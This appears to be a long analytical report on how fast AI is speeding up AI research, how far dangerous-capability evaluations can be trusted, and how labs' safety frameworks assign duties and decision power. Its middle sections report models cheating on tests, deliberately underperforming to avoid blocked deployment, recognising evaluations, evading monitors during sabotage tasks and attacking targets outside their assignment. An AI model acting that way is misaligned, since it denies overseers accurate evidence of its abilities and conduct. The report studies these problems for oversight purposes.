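The formula depends on the new lines being as good as the old ones. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, cuts Anthropic's growth in code from 8 times to 4.4 times. When he also assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, the gain per researcher falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. People may also be writing things they would not have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents at work. His overall estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

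Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of research and development depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers are 2.83 times as productive, the pace is only 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would require AI to automate over 90% of the coding.

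He finds this alarming because a company could reach a threshold of doubling very late. If it had eight times as much computing power in two years and its researchers were 3.5 times as productive, its research would be moving about five times as fast as today, but only a factor of two within that speedup would count as AI's contribution.

### Who is directing the research?

Measures of code don't capture decisions about what to try. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic addressed these decisions by rating how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

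The 26% is a share of the work, not a speed-up. If that share took people no time and the rest went no faster, the research as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The share's growth is more striking than its current level. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that growth to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A few months of ratings are weak evidence for that forecast, especially if Claude took over the easiest work first.

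Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, acted as judge. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, five months earlier, the figure was 51%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

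OpenAI set itself a goal instead of a rating. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached that goal, an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

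Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave success rates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that finishes a third of one-day tasks without help is some way from doing multi-day tasks reliably, though OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction. Success rates also vary a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

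Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data from OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts based on METR's chart. He is right about the level of performance, since Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in the spring, while OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

The evidence on growth is more mixed. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. At lower success rates, OpenAI's table shows faster growth. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would predict that it slightly more than tripled, which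 the table neither confirms nor rules out. Agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving much faster than their ability to complete them reliably.

### Asking the staff, and testing them

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model were reporting a figure of about 12, which was double what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

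Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because staff answered them quickly in a chat channel and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a review published in May, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, wording and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, that would mean the agents made each person at least 1.67 times as productive. A separate question about computing power had a median answer of 30%. Deciding what to give up probably makes people think harder than estimating a productivity multiple, but nobody had to give anything up.

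A randomised trial avoids relying on self-reports. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on real issues in open-source software, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with AI tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff in 2026. The tools have also improved greatly since the trial, so the slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. The gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is still the best reason to distrust surveys.

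When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, it could not run a proper randomised comparison because developers now liked AI so much that they didn't want to do tasks without it. A trial that loses the people and tasks that gain most from AI will understate the benefit. METR then surveyed engineers and researchers, who on average said AI had made them about twice as productive. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests a real benefit, but can't show how large it is.

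### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

METR's November assessment tried to measure the end result, which is how fast the models improve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

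The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The lower figure might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

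METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

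Anthropic's statements in 2026 had been more cautious. In August, it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling caused by AI and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

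These estimates differ less than the public argument about them suggests. They range from about 1.5 to 2, and the uncertainty in each is wider than the differences between them. But Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so a small difference can determine whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it looks as if Anthropic has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

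"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a poor summary of an estimate so close to 2. A range would have been much more informative to the public.

### Which figures have outsiders checked?

| Figure | Who produced it | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons | METR | Fithian and ErnestScribbler reanalysed the method or data |
| Training code made 52 times faster | Anthropic | None known |
| Over 80% of merged code, and eight times the output | Anthropic | METR saw internal code data, but no public audit is known |
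| Claude "leads" 26% of research | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | None known |
| Research intern and agent success rates | OpenAI | None known |
| Staff estimates of 4 and 12 times | Anthropic's staff | METR saw survey data and gave the estimates little weight |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's internal scores | Outsiders can't fully check it |

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the methods, but a much weaker one to withhold the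 size of the effect, which outsiders need to judge how much time is left to prepare.

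## How far can the test results be trusted?

A low score can rule out a danger only if the test was sound, the testers gave the model good tools and enough attempts, and the model performed as well as it could. Each of these conditions has failed in at least one documented case since 2024. Developers' conclusions were sometimes still right, but for reasons the tests had not shown.

### Weak elicitation

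Meta reported that its tests ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in a model. When other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique by AI Lab Watch. The model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's low scores were not evidence of that.

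The critique also compares scores on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic scored 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 with its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores were not comparable. If they are, changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. AI Lab Watch admits that it cherry-picked its examples, because developers publish too little about elicitation for anyone to check it systematically.

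Developers have a fairly good way to handle one part of this problem, refusals. Like OpenAI, Anthropic runs some tests on a helpful-only version. In July 2026 it reported that the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 was still well short of being able to run an influence campaign by itself. OpenAI's other method, counting refusals as correct answers, makes a model that refuses more often look more capable. Overestimating capability is the safer error when deciding on safeguards, but it makes it hard to compare one model with the next. A LessWrong review of the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that the few large gains in Astra's biology scores probably came from this adjustment.

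Neither method shows what a model could do with better tools or a larger budget, which also limited AISI's tests of Mythos Preview.

### What can ten attempts show?

Suppose a model attacks a practice network ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts with the model would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

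In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60% (two-sided 95% interval, Wilson's method). The newer version succeeded in six of ten, which gives a range of 31% to 83%. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

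Running more attempts reduces the uncertainty slowly. After n failures in a row, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 30 billion tokens, and the result would apply only to the network tested.

Using many different tasks gives a broader but often still imprecise measure of a model's ability. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that range spans about nine months of progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for overlapping substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. This criticism somewhat overstates the problem,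 because when two models attempt the same tasks, the difference between them can be clear even if their separate intervals overlap.

### Saturated and faulty tests

Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, and that those tests could "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the level of autonomy that would require ASL-4 safeguards (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026).

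Some tests also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, and three experts had reviewed each one before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. Many had tests that would reject a correct solution because it differed in a detail the problem didn't specify.

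That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set, so a programmer who did everything right might score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. Some of their successes were also suspect, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. Faulty marking lowered the scores and memorised answers raised them, but the total doesn't show which effect was larger.

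OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026, it audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so at least ten came from broken tasks, some of which accept incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

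These are coding tests, but OpenAI says such results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework. It proposes having experienced developers write new problems specifically for testing, and keeping them private so that models can't learn the answers. This would reduce memorisation, but outsiders couldn't check the problems for faults. Many biology tests are private for good reasons and have the same drawback.

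### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it counted the attempts in which Sol cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. Sol cheated often, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

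| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

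METR's usual rule makes sense for a test of research ability, because a model that steals the answer has not done the research. But the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. In a test of finding weaknesses in computer systems, some of the cheating would itself be evidence of ability.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. That was reasonable, but the test is needed most when a model jumps ahead of the trend, and an argument from the trend is least reliable in that case.

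Smaller scoring choices can matter almost as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72, according to AI Lab Watch. The answer format also matters. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI tested them on virology questions with one correct answer. When SecureBio required the models to find every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

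### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately score lower. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

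The study also found that thinking about being evaluated made o3 less likely to break rules covertly. Training against covert behaviour cut its rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but afterwards o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from o3 recognising the tests. However, a rise of about 2 percentage points can't explain a fall of nearly 13 unless o3 usually recognised the tests without mentioning it.

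In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reported that the experimental run had been part of o3's own training. The model's reasoning about being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, increased only in alignment tests and stayed at zero in capability tests. That is reassuring for most dangerous-capability evaluations. But broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work increased in both kinds of test.

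OpenAI also described a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment. The released version of o3 underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the earlier training run. So a capability test can understate a model's abilities when the model sees a reason to do badly, and a preparedness framework gives it a reason because high scores can block deployment.

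By September 2026, models commonly recognised that they were being tested. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

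OpenAI had somewhat better evidence. It reran more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so recognition that Astra put into words doesn't explain the improvement.

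Recognising a test can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut available. Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI notes that models from other developers have caused real security incidents after wrongly calling parts of a real environment simulated.

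*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong critique, questions the forbidden-shortcut result partly because of evaluation awareness, and its writer can't rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour. OpenAI partly agrees about the general problem, saying developers can treat a test in which a model reasons about the grading much like one whose answers the model saw in training.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

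All these rates count only what models write in their reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a check in which Anthropic had a model search 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. He doubts this will stay true, especially when it matters most.

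OpenAI's results for Astra support his doubt. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. It could also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so it could probably conceal only simpler tasks.

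OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because the model respected security and safety restrictions better than Sol in alignment tests. This argument is partly circular, because OpenAI needs readable reasoning to tell whether Astra behaved well in those tests for the right reasons, and the reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI also monitors the model's actions, which would expose many destructive acts. This helps much less with sandbagging, because a deliberate failure can look just like a real inability to do the task.

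METR had described a similar difficulty in June. Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra does misbehave much less, but this could also be because OpenAI trained it better. OpenAI is investigating methods that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning, and says that if the decline continues, it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

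According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts fear that OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers of a model repeatedly, will encourage rivals to go further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts worry mostly about the precedent, and Daniel Kokotajlo wants an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

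### Do the system cards support their conclusions?

Critics have long complained that developers don't explain how they get from test scores to a verdict. In 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. AI Lab Watch points out that o3 had matched or beaten experts on most of the relevant tests, and that OpenAI never explained why it still placed the model below the threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

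Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a list of 23 applicable items. Sixteen of the items were satisfied, fully or in part, by at least one report, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. None of the three reports specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong. This omission is the most serious, because it lets a developer fit almost any score to the conclusion it prefers.

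OpenAI has since improved on this by publishing the bars for Astra's main biology tests, which readers can at least dispute.

Developers can also rely on earlier reports. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because, according to its *System Card* (2026), the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence" in places, partly because the models that judged Opus 4.8's behaviour were very similar to it. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Reusing an assessment saves work when two models are alike, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second.

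METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. When it reviewed Anthropic's published case, METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone.

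Reports from outside evaluators also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. METR discloses more than most. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block some conclusions, though METR says it changed none of them at OpenAI's request. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models and could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

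### What does "we cannot rule it out" cost?

Developers increasingly respond to these problems by strengthening a model's safeguards unless they can show that it doesn't need them. This is the right default when the tests are unreliable and the harm could be irreversible, because if developers waited for proof of danger, weaknesses in their own tests would let them avoid adding safeguards.

After deciding in August 2026 that Astra might have reached Critical, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and for other cyber-related work. The requirement delayed a significant number of projects, which stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard.

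If "we cannot rule it out" becomes the routine answer, it will also convey little about the model. A developer that wants to rule out a success rate above 5% on some attack, at the 95% confidence level, needs to see 59 failures in a row. With only ten attempts, it could not rule out that rate even if the model failed every time. The same safeguards would then apply to a model that had barely reached the threshold and to one far beyond it, and legitimate users would face restrictions that might be unnecessary. The developer would also have less reason to pay for a better test, since it would already know what it was going to do.

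A developer can avoid some of this by deciding and stating which results would rule the danger out before it tests a model, and by running enough attempts to make those results possible.

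## What must a developer do once a threshold is crossed, and who decides?

Once a model crosses a threshold, or its developer can't rule out that it has, the developer must protect the model's weights and limit what users can get from it. The developer may also have to control how its own staff use the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most in how early these duties begin and how firmly they bind the company. At all three, people inside the company or on its board judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

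### Duties at each threshold

The table covers OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google's of April 2026 and Anthropic's of July 2026, the newest versions as of the end of November 2026.

| Threshold | Main duties | When they apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI High | Security for the weights; safeguards against misuse; for cyber, also safeguards against a misaligned model | Security during development, misuse safeguards before release, misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
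| OpenAI Critical | Safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard, and a halt until OpenAI has set that standard | During development |
| Anthropic CB-1 | The protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), or better | At all times |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use | At all times |
| Anthropic automated R&D | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, published reports | No stated stage |
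| Google weapons, cyber and manipulation levels | Recommended security level 2+; safeguards supported by a safety case | Security during development, safeguards before release |
| Google AI research levels | Recommended security level 3 or 4; safeguards supported by a safety case | Security during development, safeguards before release and high-risk internal use |

The High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly restricts release. OpenAI may train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, as long as it secures the weights, but it may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The rule for cyber capabilities is stricter because a model that can hack might also break through the systems that contain and monitor it, and OpenAI would then have trouble tracking the model's other risks.

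The company promised to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified what safeguards and security would be enough. It had not specified these as of April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For weapons and hacking, its staff can keep developing the model and using it internally before anyone reviews that argument. The security levels are recommendations, and Google can accept less if, for example, its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. This makes some sense, because protecting one model achieves little when thieves can get the same ability elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.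 OpenAI has a narrower exception. It can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The two are close for known biological and chemical weapons but far apart for automated AI research. There, Anthropic recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would probably fail, but promises only "moonshot" research projects that might lead to such security. A developer could therefore do everything in Anthropic's own plan and still fall short of what Anthropic considers safe.

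To make up for this, Anthropic relies heavily on publishing its reasoning. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

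Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for better safeguards. These are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal, set in February 2026, was to have an internal method that found jailbreaks, or prompts that get round a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. This is weaker evidence than an outside test because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but a published deadline would at least have made a failure visible.

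### What the safeguards prevent

A criminal group that wants a model's help with an attack could steal the model, trick the public version into helping, or get an account with fewer restrictions. Each route needs a different defence, and none of these defences does much to prevent harm that a model causes without any criminal involved.

Weight security protects a model's weights from theft. A stolen copy can run on private computers, beyond the reach of the developer's filters, and the developer can't take it back. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the secure network, since the weights are a very large file. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. Other defences include checks on staff with access to the weights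 and rules that prevent one person from reaching them alone.

Developers usually grade security by the kind of attacker it should stop from stealing a model's weights. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 to stop attackers who don't work for a state, and ASL-4 to stop states. Google uses a similar scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 2+ on that scale adds defences against insiders and well-resourced private groups, but a determined intelligence service might still get through. Google considers this enough for a model that could help with biological weapons, because the people such a model would help most are not skilled at stealing weights. That reasoning doesn't cover a state that steals the weights and then leaks them.

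Security at these companies has probably been worse than their written standards suggest. By late November 2026, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

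Misuse classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's own service and can block dangerous ones. They are useful because refusal training can fail. If a user gets the model to answer a dangerous request by framing it as fiction, the classifier can still block the answer. Some newer classifiers examine the model's internal activity instead of its text, which makes it harder to hide a request behind unusual wording. All of them sometimes block harmless work, especially in biology and security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

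With restricted access, safeguards block less legitimate work. The developer checks who a user is and then lifts some of the blocks, so a hospital's security team can use the model to look for flaws but an anonymous user can't. This keeps out strangers, but it doesn't stop an approved user from turning malicious or losing control of an account.

If a model might act on its own, the developer needs different arguments that it is safe. OpenAI's framework lists several. The model might be unable to carry out the harm by itself, or be reliably well behaved, or people and other models might be able to catch harmful actions in time. It might also lack the access to other systems that it would need to do damage. The first argument gets weaker with each generation of models. The last conflicts with the purpose of agents, which are useful mainly because they can act on other systems.

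### Who recommends, decides and overrules

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | No named body | "The appropriate governance function" | No named body |

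At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report then describes each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose tighter conditions.

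The advisory group can't block a release. The leadership may reject its advice, and only the board is above the leadership. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. A group of company leaders with a product waiting is more likely to be too lax than too cautious, so this instruction guards against the less likely mistake.

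The Safety Advisory Group also depends on the staff who run and interpret the tests. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right from published documents, because the framework specifies what the advisers must receive but not how many people must be available to produce it.

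At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report and on the training and release plans that follow from it. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. But the board and the Trust must both approve the decision if Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals impose similar risks anyway. This is a good rule, because a company in a race can always use that excuse. However, the rule depends on the two executives admitting that they are relying on it.

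The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

Anthropic must get an outside review only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Its August estimate fell just short of that threshold. METR reviewed the relevant part of the August report anyway, but under this rule a small change in an uncertain estimate can decide whether Anthropic has to allow a review. An AI-written Swedish article, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated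 research, outside review of heavily redacted reports is now compulsory.

Google used to be more open about who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, quotes an earlier version of its framework that gave three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The short governance section of the April 2026 version mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no person or body. The same councils may still approve response plans, but readers can't tell from the current document whom to hold responsible for a bad decision.

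None of these documents gives anyone outside the company or its governing bodies the power to stop a release. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed giving regulators that power, along with the power to block training and internal use.

### Four precautionary decisions

The first of these decisions was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. It also had to check that the model didn't need ASL-4. Without that check, a company could respond to an unexpectedly capable model by moving up only one level when the model needed more.

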